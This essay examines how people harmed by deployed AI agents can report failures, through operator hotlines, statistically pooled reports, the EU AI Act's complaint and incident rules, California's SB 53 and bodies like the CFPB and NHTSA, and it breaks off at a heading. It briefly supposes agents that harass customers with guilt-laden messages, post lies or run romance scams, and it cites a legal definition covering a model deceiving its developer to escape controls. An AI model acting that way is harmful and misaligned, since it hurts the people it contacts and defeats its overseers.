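Some actions can't be undone. Chan and colleagues give the example of a robot physically injuring someone, and suggest that preventing the action or compensating the victim may be more appropriate than a rollback. But an urgent line may not prevent the injury. In October 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Even a call answered in 30 seconds would probably have come too late.

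Many office tasks become irreversible more slowly, which gives an operator time to catch mistakes. The insurer could wait a few days before telling the hospital about a refusal, or have a person check any refusal that affects treatment in the next two weeks. A passenger whose trip is wrongly cancelled by a booking agent has less time, because the airline may resell her seat within minutes. She needs a safeguard before the cancellation, such as requiring the agent to wait for her confirmation.

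## The case for pooling many reports to find patterns

An urgent line works best when one call is enough to reveal the fault, as it was with the missing invoice page. Some faults don't show in any single case. Suppose the claims agent is slightly too strict with patients of one hospital group. Each refusal letter gives a plausible reason, and a reviewer of one claim may well agree with it. Somebody would have to compare hundreds of refusals to see the bias.

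Medicine has pooled reports this way for decades. In 1962, Congress required American drug companies to report harmful reactions to their products (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*). Regulators now run similar schemes for vaccines, medical devices and cars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same kind of reporting for AI systems already in use.

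### Reports about one named system

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest proposal for AI. Its scheme covers one named system, such as a chatbot or a bank's loan algorithm. Anyone in the affected population, which can include people who never use the system, may report a specific bad experience with it. An administrator decides beforehand which patterns will lead to which action, so that the reports get used, and combines the reports as they arrive.

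An insurer could pool reports about its AI claims agent by asking every refused claimant which hospital treated them and what they think went wrong. It might commit to rechecking all recent refusals for any hospital whose patients appear in the reports too often.

The AI Incident Database and similar collections instead gather separate events, mostly from the news, that involve any AI system. One entry records that police in New Orleans used banned facial-recognition software. The harm came from the police using it, so the entry is little help in estimating how often the software itself fails.

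Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, usually concern one system, but the company treats each flaw as a separate thing to fix. A bounty hunter could submit the missing invoice page, because anyone who sees it once knows it is a fault. Excess strictness towards one hospital's patients shows only across many cases, so a bounty hunter would have no single flaw to submit.

Dai and colleagues knew of no scheme like theirs in mainstream use for AI when they revised their proposal in June 2026. The evidence for it therefore comes from a statistical argument, tests on old data, and a few projects that did part of what they propose.

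### Who should run the scheme

A vendor that runs its own scheme knows when it changed the system, can collect more data at once, and can fix the fault. OpenAI, for instance, withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 after about a week of complaints on social media. But a vendor can also make the scheme too narrow, ignore the results, or keep them to itself.

A client, such as a hospital that buys an AI product, can't rewrite the product, but it can tell its staff when not to use it and press the vendor for changes. This makes the client a good place to pool reports if it suffers from the faults too. A hospital doesn't want wrong doses in its records, whereas an insurer has less reason to count its wrongful refusals.

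An outsider, such as a charity or a government agency, has no product to protect and can bring in journalists or lawyers. But it knows little beyond what people report, can't change the system, and may run out of money. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a browser extension that checked drivers' pay and no longer exists.

The outsider also lacks the operator's totals. If 42% of reports come from one hospital group's patients, the outsider can't tell whether that is disproportionate until the insurer supplies the group's share of all claimants. When an agent emails strangers, perhaps only the operator knows how many people it has contacted. A recipient who can't identify the agent also won't know which scheme to report to. An outsider could collect the reports while the operator supplies the totals, but only if the operator agreed or the law required it.

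### From a share of reports to a risk of harm

Suppose patients of one hospital group make up 20% of claimants and send 42% of the reports. The agent may be treating them worse, or they may just complain more. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an administrator can conclude from such a disparity.

Let G mean that a person belongs to the group, Y that the person suffered the harm, and R that the person sent a report. P(Y | G) is then the probability of harm for a member of the group, and P(Y) is the probability for the whole population. Their ratio is the group's relative risk, which is what the administrator wants to know:

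relative risk = P(Y | G) / P(Y)

The administrator can't observe this. What it can observe is how far the group is overrepresented among the reports. Suppose it establishes that the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population:

P(G | R) / P(G) ≥ β

It also has to limit how much more readily the group reports. For the whole population, the number of reports per case of harm is P(R) / P(Y). The assumption is that the group's figure is at most b times as high:

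P(R | G) / P(Y | G) ≤ b × P(R) / P(Y)

The proof takes two steps. Rearranging the assumption gives

P(Y | G) / P(Y) ≥ (1/b) × P(R | G) / P(R)

The left side is the relative risk. By Bayes' rule, P(R | G) / P(R) on the right equals P(G | R) / P(G), which is at least β. Therefore

relative risk ≥ β / b

If a group's share of reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, and it reports at most 1.25 times as readily as average, its risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. For the claims agent, the hospital group's patients are overrepresented by a factor of 42 / 20 = 2.1. If the insurer assumes that these patients report at most 1.5 times as readily as average, it can conclude that they are at least 2.1 / 1.5 = 1.4 times as likely as the average claimant to get a wrongful refusal.

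R counts every report, including those from people whose refusals were correct, so b must account for mistaken reports as well as people's willingness to report. A group that makes many mistaken reports will have a high number of reports per case of harm, even if its wronged members are no more likely to report than those in other groups.

A second result gives a minimum rate of harm. Let t be the rate at which harmed members of the group report, and f the rate at which unharmed members do, both divided by the average reporting rate for the population. If a fraction h of the group suffers harm, the group's overrepresentation is th + f(1 − h). When that is at least β, and t is greater than f, h must be at least (β − f) / (t − f). With β = 1.5, f = 1 and t = 2, at least half of the group has suffered harm. This strong conclusion from a modest excess of reports depends on t and f, which the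 administrator has to assume.

### Why the reports can't reveal b

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1,000 of 50,000 claims, and all 100 reports are sound. The hospital group accounts for 10,000 of the claims and 42 of the reports.

One possibility is that a tenth of wronged claimants report, whatever their hospital. The agent has then wronged 420 people in the group and 580 outside it, and the group's risk is 2.1 times the average. Another possibility is that the agent treats everyone alike and has wronged 200 people in the group and 800 outside it, but the group's patients report more often, at 21% against about 7% for the rest. Both possibilities produce the same 100 reports, so the insurer can't tell from the reports alone which is true.

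The difference can arise unintentionally, for example if one hospital prints the reporting address on its discharge papers. A hospital group might also create it deliberately by urging every refused patient to file a report, because hospitals want insurers to pay. The insurer would then need a much larger b.

Evidence about b has to come from outside the reports. The insurer could recheck a random sample of refusals from inside and outside the group, then see how many of the wrongly refused claimants had reported. Even a small sample could show whether a value of b like 1.5 is plausible, and a large enough one would measure the harm directly, making the reports unnecessary for this purpose.

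### Checking after every report

Even the 42% is uncertain at first, since 42 reports out of 100 could come from a group whose long-run share is 35%. Waiting for thousands of reports would resolve this uncertainty, but the fault would continue in the meantime. Running an ordinary statistical test every week raises the total chance of a false alarm with each check. A sequential test keeps that total below a chosen limit, however often the administrator checks.

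One test that Dai and colleagues use works like a bet. Say the insurer wants to know whether the hospital group's share of reports exceeds 30%, which is 1.5 times its share of claimants. The insurer starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.35, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the group's true share is 30%, the average multiplier is exactly 1 (0.3 × 1.35 + 0.7 × 0.85), so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 10 is then at most one in ten. If it reaches 10, the insurer has good reason to think that the true share is above 30%.

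Watching ten groups at once creates ten chances of a false alarm, so the insurer should wait until a group's stake reaches 100. The published version also adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive. If two groups are overrepresented by the same factor, the tests tend to take longer to detect the smaller one.

### Tests on vaccines and mortgages

Two federal health agencies in the United States have long run a scheme of this general kind, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Patients can report suspected side effects, while manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. Officials look for side effects that appear more often than expected after a particular vaccine. An excess leads to further research and, where necessary, a public warning.

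In early 2021, doctors published case studies of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analyses of pooled reports confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk. Dai and colleagues replayed the VAERS myocarditis reports in the order they arrived, dividing people into 29 groups by age and sex. They assumed that no group sends unfounded reports at more than twice the average reporting rate (β = 2). The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241.

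That is very few reports, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. A real administrator would have needed the doctors' case studies, or some other clue, to pick it out from all the reported side effects. The researchers also estimated the number of vaccinated people in each group by multiplying separate figures for age and sex.

The mortgage test was harder. Journalists had found racial disparities in American loan approvals from 2019, even after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues used data on about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted applicants as harmed if they were refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had collected reports, so the researchers simulated three scenarios for refused applicants: those with healthy finances reported most, all of them reported, or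 those with the worst finances reported most.

The table gives the betting test's results, averaged over 100 random orderings of the reports. The number in brackets is the true relative risk of the first group the test flagged.

| β | Healthiest applicants report most | All refused applicants report | Worst-off applicants report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 reports (1.70) | 519 reports (1.65) | 403 reports (1.65) |
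| 1.4 | 1,542 reports (1.77) | 1,073 reports (1.72) | 718 reports (1.68) |
| 1.6 | 4,157 reports (1.82) | 2,714 reports (1.75) | 1,688 reports (1.71) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 reports (1.98) | 9,977 reports (1.89) | 4,629 reports (1.76) |

The flagged groups were in fact worse off, even when most reports came from people with weak applications. Raising β found slightly worse-off groups but required many more reports. With β at 1.8 and the healthiest applicants reporting most, one of the 100 runs never raised an alarm. It makes sense to start with a low β and raise it later, which is mathematically valid.

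At β = 1.6, with the worst-off applicants reporting most, the test raised its first alarm sooner, after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. In that simulation, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per case of harm as the population did (b = 2.7). The guaranteed relative risk is then 1.6 / 2.7, or about 0.6, which is not evidence of extra harm.

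### What doctors reported about an AI scribe

The closest thing to a trial of pooling reports on a working AI product comes from a large American hospital system. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied doctors' comments about an AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. Doctors could type a comment in the app after each appointment. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the scribe in 50,123 appointments and left 467 comments.

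The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings, removed groups that had nothing to do with safety, and grouped the rest again. Of the remaining comments, 18.5% were about medication, including misspelled drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for tapering a drug. Another 9.5% were about mix-ups over who said what or who was in the room. Doctors also reported that the scribe recorded conditions that patients didn't have.

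These are useful leads for a hospital, which could warn its doctors to check doses with particular care, but they aren't rates of error. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left any comment, and one of them left 151. A group of comments about sleep medicine, 17.2% of the total, seems to reflect one specialist who likes to give feedback, so its size may not mean that the scribe is bad at sleep medicine. The group remained even when the researchers limited each doctor to ten comments.

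A lack of reports was no more informative, since a doctor can correct a note without telling anyone. The study was exploratory and does not describe any later change to the scribe.

The main gap for affected people is that the patients had no part in it. A patient knows whether she takes a drug once or twice a day, and she may read the note after the doctor has missed a mistake in it. Patients' reports would probably contain more misunderstandings than doctors' reports do, but they could also reveal errors that no doctor noticed.

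### Viewers who reported YouTube

Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, built an extension called RegretsReporter to study YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which YouTube wouldn't open to outsiders. The extension let people flag videos they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) covers July 2020 to May 2021, when 37,380 people installed the extension and Mozilla counted 3,362 reports from 1,662 of them.

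YouTube had recommended 71% of the flagged videos, but that may only be because people watch mostly recommended videos. The extension also recorded how many videos people watched, so Mozilla could calculate rates. Volunteers flagged 13.9 of every 10,000 videos that YouTube recommended, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 that they found by searching. The rate was 11.0 in countries where English is the main language and 17.5 elsewhere.

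The last comparison depends on b. If viewers in non-English-speaking countries flag videos 1.6 times as readily as viewers in English-speaking countries, the gap disappears. Mozilla acknowledges that differences in reporting culture might explain some of it. Mozilla also deliberately left "regret" undefined. Its research assistants judged that about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's guidelines badly enough that YouTube shouldn't host or recommend them. The other reports may reflect real distress, but a company can dismiss them more easily.

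According to Tubefilter (2021), YouTube said publicly that it hadn't been able to review Mozilla's data or definition of "regrettable". It has never linked a particular change in its algorithm to the study, so nobody outside the company can tell what the reports achieved.

Even a vendor that collects huge numbers of complaints may do little with them. Mozilla later used the extension to test YouTube's feedback buttons in a randomised experiment, and concluded in *Does This Button Work?* that they were inadequate for preventing unwanted recommendations. Android Central reported in *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* that the "not interested" button prevented 11% of them and the dislike button 12%. The button for blocking a channel prevented 43%.

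### Drivers who pooled their pay records

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) had a clearer result. The researchers built the tool with a Colorado union of ride-hailing drivers. In 2023 the union had backed a transparency bill that failed, and some organisers thought legislators had believed the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could cite internal data. Drivers suspected that the companies kept too much of each fare, but they could lose their accounts for asking what passengers had paid.

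After a driver gives permission once, the FairFare software collects his whole history of Uber trips, including what each passenger paid. The researchers gathered 76,625 rides from 45 of the union's drivers and found that Uber kept an average of 30% of the fare, excluding tips. Uber's share had peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022. Drivers who answered a survey guessed that Uber was taking 55%, but the comparable true figure was 33%.

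This is a good argument for pooling records as well as complaints. Complaints alone would have reproduced the drivers' exaggerated belief, however many drivers contributed. Complete trip histories also include the rides that didn't annoy a driver enough to report, though they still cover only the drivers who sign up.

Colorado's governor signed a bill in June 2024 that has required ride-hailing companies since February 2025 to show drivers and passengers what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Dai and colleagues credit FairFare with "direct legislative impact", but Calacci and colleagues are more careful. They can't trace any phrase in the law to their data, and the evidence of influence comes from an interview with two organisers from a union they had worked with closely. The organisers felt better prepared for negotiations and found that extreme cases, such as rides where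 Uber kept 80% or more, persuaded people better than averages did.

### Small numbers, rare harms and the person who reported

Critics can object that most operators will never receive enough reports. The claims insurer gets about 18 reports a week at 5% uptake. If the insurer is watching ten groups and the hospital group's long-run share is 42%, the betting test described above needs about 145 reports to raise the alarm. That takes eight weeks, during which the agent wrongly refuses about 480 people. The same fault would show in the insurer's refusal totals within two days. Reports could help show whom the fault affects, but for one insurer they would be a slow way to discover it.

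Pooling makes more sense across operators. If ten similar insurers use the same agent with the same fault, their combined reports reach 145 in about four working days. By then, about 480 people across all ten insurers have been wrongly refused. If each insurer waited for its own reports to reach 145, the total would be about 4,800.

Rare harms are a more serious problem. If a group is just as overrepresented but makes up only 1% of claimants, a well-tuned betting test would need roughly 4,200 reports. Collecting that many would take one insurer more than four years, and ten insurers pooling their reports more than five months. A scheme that waited for statistical proof would in effect ignore such a group.

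The people running a reporting channel shouldn't wait for proof when the harm is severe. The doctors who first suspected myocarditis had only a few cases. Somebody should read even an isolated report of a dangerous refusal on the day it arrives. Gailmard and colleagues warn that if a scheme invites reports of everything, reviewers can miss the serious ones among the trivial ones. They would start with a short list of severe events that developers must report, and accept voluntary reports of lesser harms from users. Voluntary schemes tend to miss many events, so a small number of reports doesn't show that a system is safe.

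Finally, pooling reports mainly helps people affected later. The woman whose operation is on Tuesday gains nothing from a pattern that emerges in eight weeks. Dai and colleagues accept that people won't report if it is too much trouble, and a person who expects no answer has little reason to report. The American consumer finance regulator instead emphasizes the individual case, sending each complaint to the bank concerned for a reply.

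An insurer can do both with one message. The person who answers the urgent line deals with the woman's claim and adds her hospital and the reason for the refusal to the pool. The pool may also help her later. If she suspects that the agent is too strict with her hospital's patients, she can't prove it from her own letter, but a pattern across hundreds of refusals would support her complaint. The administrator would have to keep her contact details to tell her about the pattern, but some people will report only if they can stay anonymous.

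## The case for an outside body with legal powers

Urgent lines and report pools both rely on the operator's cooperation. The insurer decides how many people answer its line and what they may do, and it keeps the money whenever nobody contests a wrongful refusal. It may face no consequences for ignoring the flags it receives. Mozilla likewise had no power to make YouTube act on its study. Supporters of an outside body conclude that affected people need a right to complain to someone who can compel an answer.

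An outside body with legal powers could make the insurer reply to the claimant, hand over the agent's logs and fix the fault. Most recent AI laws instead make companies report severe incidents to a government office, and the company itself judges whether an event was severe enough to report.

### What affected people can do under the EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken its rules complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that the complainant needs no specific interest in the case, so a charity or a bystander can complain as well as the person affected.

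The right to complain is limited. According to *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work. A complaint therefore works more like an incident report, since it may prompt an inspection but doesn't in itself get a refused claim paid. The complainant must also allege a breach of the Act, and an insurer can misread an invoice without committing one.

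Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, an organisation that bases a decision on a high-risk AI system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision to the person affected. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge a decision if they can't see the reasons for it. The woman whose invoice lost a page could show that the insurer was wrong if it told her just one thing, that the agent had found no treatment code.

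She might not be entitled to it, though. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for life and health insurance, and AI that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits or healthcare. It doesn't explicitly include AI that decides private insurance claims. Someone refused by a public health scheme could therefore have a right to an explanation that a private insurer's customer lacks.

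Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Those protections cover what people learn through their work, so they help a claims clerk who notices a fault in an AI agent but not the claimant affected by it.

Older laws may help her more. The European Commission's *Recital 170* confirms that the Act leaves existing remedies in place, and Steptoe describes the Act's rights as limited compared with those in other EU laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation. Under that regulation, a person can usually ask for a human to review a significant decision made about them entirely by software. If the insurer ignores her, she can complain to a data protection authority.

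### What companies have to report

Under the Act, an AI system's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market or into use, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it. The deployer is usually the operator. An insurer that builds its own claims agent is both provider and deployer.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. They have to report as soon as they establish a likely causal link, and no later than 15 days after they or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

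The company must investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in ways that might obscure the cause. Otherwise, an engineer who repairs the invoice reader could erase the evidence of why it failed.

Affected people have no formal part in this process, although a flag from one of them could start the reporting deadline running. Once a claimant has told the insurer that a wrongful refusal put her in hospital, the insurer can hardly say it was unaware. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. That system would work better with reports from the people who can see the harm.

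The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. For instance, it is unclear how much property has to be harmed before the harm is serious.

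### Rights that arrive before the rules they depend on

All four articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as deciding on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

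The postponed rules include the ones that define which systems are high-risk. Articles 73 and 86 cover only high-risk systems, so they seem to have almost nothing to apply to in December 2026. This is an inference from the dates taken together, and a regulator might read them differently. The legislators also postponed a duty on deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, 2026).

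The legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. That is a fair reason to give companies more time, since they would have had to comply with rules whose details were missing. It is a less convincing reason to delay explanations, which an insurer could give without any technical standard.

In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi and eight other groups object that the delay leaves people without safeguards for longer. They also warn that the delay encourages companies to launch early, because a system on the market before the deadline may escape the full obligations until someone substantially modifies it. An insurer could start using its agent in November 2027, hoping to escape those obligations, but it would have to avoid significant changes to the agent's design, which may be difficult with a technology that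 changes every few months.

People can already use Article 85 to complain about banned practices, or about an AI system that talks to them without making clear that it is AI, because those parts of the Act already apply. For now, a volunteer who gets emails from an undisclosed agent may have better grounds for a complaint than someone whose insurance claim an agent has wrongly refused.

### Finding the right authority

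The Act required countries to name their authorities by August 2025. An undated list in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* gives contact points for eight of the 27 member states, and three of those contact points are provisional. Germany had no entry but has since passed a law.

That law, which the Bundesgesetzblatt published as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), has applied since 29 July. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, the central office for complaints. The office forwards each complaint to the responsible authority and tells the complainant which one it is. A complaint about an insurer's claims agent would go to BaFin, the financial regulator, and one about a state government's benefits agent would go to an authority in that state.

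A single office for complaints is a sensible answer to overlapping regulators, provided that complainants still know whom to contact once it passes their case on. Germany's consumer federation, vzbv (2025), wanted people to keep communicating through the central office even after another authority took over. In a statement to parliament, Blinn (2026) also asked for an easy-to-use complaints system.

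If an AI company builds an agent on its own model and sells it to the insurer, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the AI company, while the national authority remains responsible for the insurer. The AI Office can act on an Article 85 complaint. If a national authority asks it to step in, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. In four months, the faulty claims agent would wrongly refuse about 1,000 more people.

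This is a strong argument against relying on an outside body alone. The urgent line has to come first, with the regulator taking cases when the operator doesn't respond.

Critics also doubt that regulators can understand a complex agent, but regulators will have legal powers to investigate one. According to the European Commission, market surveillance authorities can examine a provider's documentation, data and source code. The AI Office can order companies to explain their systems and keep relevant data, inspect their premises, appoint outside experts, and impose fines. It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough people to use these powers. The Omnibus calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

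Equality bodies and similar authorities may find it harder to obtain documents that companies keep under the Act, because they must now go through the market surveillance authority. EDRi lists this access among the safeguards that the Omnibus weakens or complicates, although these bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

### California, New York and China

California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, deals with far larger disasters and applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

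The law also requires the office to set up a way for the public to report these incidents. The office must review the companies' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. Its first annual summary, due from January 2027, may show whether anyone uses the public channel.

An event is a critical safety incident if people die or get hurt because a developer loses control of a model, or because someone steals or tampers with the model's weights. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident, through certain kinds of conduct such as a cyberattack, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.

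New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and is due to take effect in January 2027. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, noted that the bill covered safety incidents. The EU's definition of an incident also includes violations of people's rights.

China comes closer to making companies deal with ordinary complaints. Wei and Heim explain that its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to create channels through which users can report problems, and to report illegal content to the government. Companies must also publish their procedure and time limits for handling complaints, and users can complain to the authorities. But the rules apply to services offered to the public, so an insurer that used an agent only to decide claims would probably fall outside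 them.

### Most wrongful refusals are too small to report

The claims agent wrongly refuses 12 people a day, or about 3,000 in a working year. If each refusal costs the claimant $2,000, claimants lose about $6 million a year.

At that rate, the losses would take about 167 years to reach California's threshold of $1 billion. Even then they wouldn't count, because they wouldn't come from a single incident and because wrongly refusing claims isn't the kind of conduct the law covers. The insurer also doesn't develop frontier models, so the law doesn't require it to report anything.

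The EU's definition would cover more cases. Suppose the claims agent were a high-risk system, and one in 100 of the people it wrongly refused missed treatment and became seriously ill. About 30 cases a year could then be serious incidents. The other 2,970 people would have lost money, lost sleep or put off something less urgent. A $2,000 refusal probably isn't serious harm to property, but 3,000 of them might be if someone added them up. Unlawful discrimination against one group could also count as a breach of fundamental rights.

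High reporting thresholds make sense for incidents that need an urgent response from a regulator. If every insurer had to report every wrong letter within 15 days, there would be too many reports to read. But most of the harm from everyday agents falls below these thresholds and is left to complaints, so it matters whether complaints get an answer.

### A bureau that makes companies answer

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in the United States is a large working example of such a body. Someone who finds a wrong charge or a mistake in a credit report, for example, fills in a form. The bureau forwards it to the company, which should normally reply within 15 days, or within 60 if it needs longer. The customer can read the reply and comment on it, and the bureau publishes a record of the complaint without the customer's name.

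A company has to review the case and put its answer where a regulator can see it, whereas a claimant who emails the company about a refusal may get no reply. The bureau doesn't decide who is right, and many companies reply that they did nothing wrong. The staff who take complaints need few technical skills, because the company has to explain its own system.

The bureau received more than three million complaints in 2024, most of them about credit reports, and companies answer almost all of those it forwards. The total was nearly twice the previous year's, but some of that growth came from businesses that send complaints in bulk for their customers, so the volume is a poor measure of how much harm companies do.

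An AI version could follow the same steps. The claimant names the insurer and attaches the refusal letter. The outside body forwards it and requires an answer from a person who has checked the agent's records. If 50 complaints mention the same hospital, the body can ask the insurer to recheck every similar refusal. At 15 days per answer, the agent would wrongly refuse about 130 more people before the insurer had to explain the first case, so this is no replacement for an urgent line. (The CFPB itself couldn't help this claimant, because American states regulate insurance.)

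A public body's capacity also depends on politics. In 2025, the CFPB's leadership tried to dismiss about nine in ten of its staff, which led to a long court battle, and Congress cut the limit on its funding by almost half. A right to complain does little for people if the body has no staff to forward their complaints. An operator's own reporting line at least has a budget that doesn't change with elections.

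### Vehicle defects

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety in the United States, uses complaints differently. Drivers send it tens of thousands of reports a year about faults in their cars, and its staff look for signs of a common defect. The agency can open an investigation, demand the manufacturer's records and order a recall, but drivers shouldn't expect it to resolve problems with their own cars.

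A small number of complaints can be enough to start this process. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 owners, fewer than one per 1,000 cars, had complained over nine months that their cars braked for no reason. People affected by AI agents are in a similar position to these owners, who were reporting how software behaved without being able to see why.

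Carmakers must also regularly send NHTSA data on matters such as injuries, complaints and warranty claims, and notify it within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. The agency can then check drivers' reports against the carmakers' own information.

Companies may still resist. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear rules on which documents they had to hand over, denied that defects existed, gave NHTSA confusing answers, and insisted that problems had nothing to do with safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problems NHTSA had identified. An insurer might likewise describe a fault in its agent as a difference in how people interpret the policy. A regulator would need the right to see the agent's decisions as well as the insurer's description of them.

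### Public reports alongside mandatory ones

In a paper hosted by the research organisation RAND, Wei and Heim looked at incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight have reporting systems beyond independent databases. Mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while voluntary reporting can cover near misses and smaller faults.

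They conclude that mandatory reports alone may not be enough, because severe events are rare and the relevant knowledge is spread among many people. They also cite evidence that letting the public report to regulators improves product safety, and suggest it works especially well where the regulator can act. Knowledge of an AI agent's failure is also spread among people, since the insurer knows what its agent did and the claimant knows whether she had the operation.

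Mandatory reporting can change how companies behave. In one analysis that Wei and Heim cite, identity-theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% when states made companies report data breaches to their attorneys general, which may be because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

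In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2024) review healthcare, transport and cybersecurity as well as existing AI databases. They propose mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and an easily accessible route for the public. All reports would go to an independent body under common rules, so that researchers could compare them.

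Dixon and Frase argue that each reporting route misses something. Healthcare's voluntary schemes missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. The two main AI databases classified harm differently, and a wrongful refusal that no newspaper reports is unlikely to appear in either. Dixon and Frase also want an independent agency to investigate the causes of major incidents, as transport accident boards do.

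This would be a good way to learn from failures, but on its own it wouldn't oblige the insurer to answer the claimant. Her report needs to go to the insurer with a deadline for a response, as CFPB complaints do, and also to the people looking for patterns.

When a system tries both to learn from incidents and to hold companies to account, the threat of punishment can make people keep quiet. Wei and Heim found that such systems are rare. Aviation separates the two aims. NASA collects confidential safety reports from aviation workers, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. A similar one for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

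An outside body's power to fine companies is less likely to deter reports from affected people than from staff. A claimant who reports an insurer's mistake isn't confessing to anything, so the regulator can use her report against the insurer without discouraging her. A clerk who set up the agent badly may need a promise of confidentiality before he will talk. An outside body could therefore take the claimant's complaint itself and leave the clerk's account to a separate organisation that can't fine his employer.

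## Can people tell that an agent has failed, and whose it is?

To use an urgent line, a pool of reports or a regulator, people have to know that something went wrong and who is responsible. A claimant whose insurer wrongly refuses her claim may not realise that the refusal is a mistake, even though the insurer's name is on the letter. A volunteer whom an agent attacks online knows what went wrong but may not know who is responsible for the agent.

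### Failures people can see and failures they can't

Some failures are obvious to the people they affect. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent whose task is to stop customers cancelling. It discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates until it is harassing people. A customer can see that the messages are wrong without knowing that software wrote them, and she knows which company to complain to.

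People can notice a false statement about themselves only if they come across it. Someone may soon find a lie that an agent posts on a forum she reads, but not one that it emails to her employer. An agent that runs romance scams may talk to hundreds of people at once, each of whom sees only their own conversation with a charming correspondent.

Wrongful refusals are even harder to recognise. With the 2% fault, 12 of the insurer's 72 daily refusals are mistakes, so a claimant who assumes the insurer is right will be correct five times out of six. A letter listing the facts behind the decision would help claimants spot some faults, such as the missing invoice page.

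If the agent is too strict with one hospital's patients, however, every fact in the letter may be accurate. To notice the problem, she would need the letter to include a comparison, such as the insurer's refusal rate for all claims (12%) and for those from her hospital (18%). The insurer already has these figures. A high rate could have an innocent explanation, such as the hospital doing more cosmetic surgery, but it would give her a reason to ask.

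A useful notice would therefore include the facts and the policy rule behind the decision, comparison figures where they exist, a reference number, and a way to reach a person. It should arrive before the decision does any damage, and it should include the fact that an agent made the decision. Knowing this won't get her claim paid, but she will learn that the same mistake may have affected other people.

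### What the law makes companies disclose

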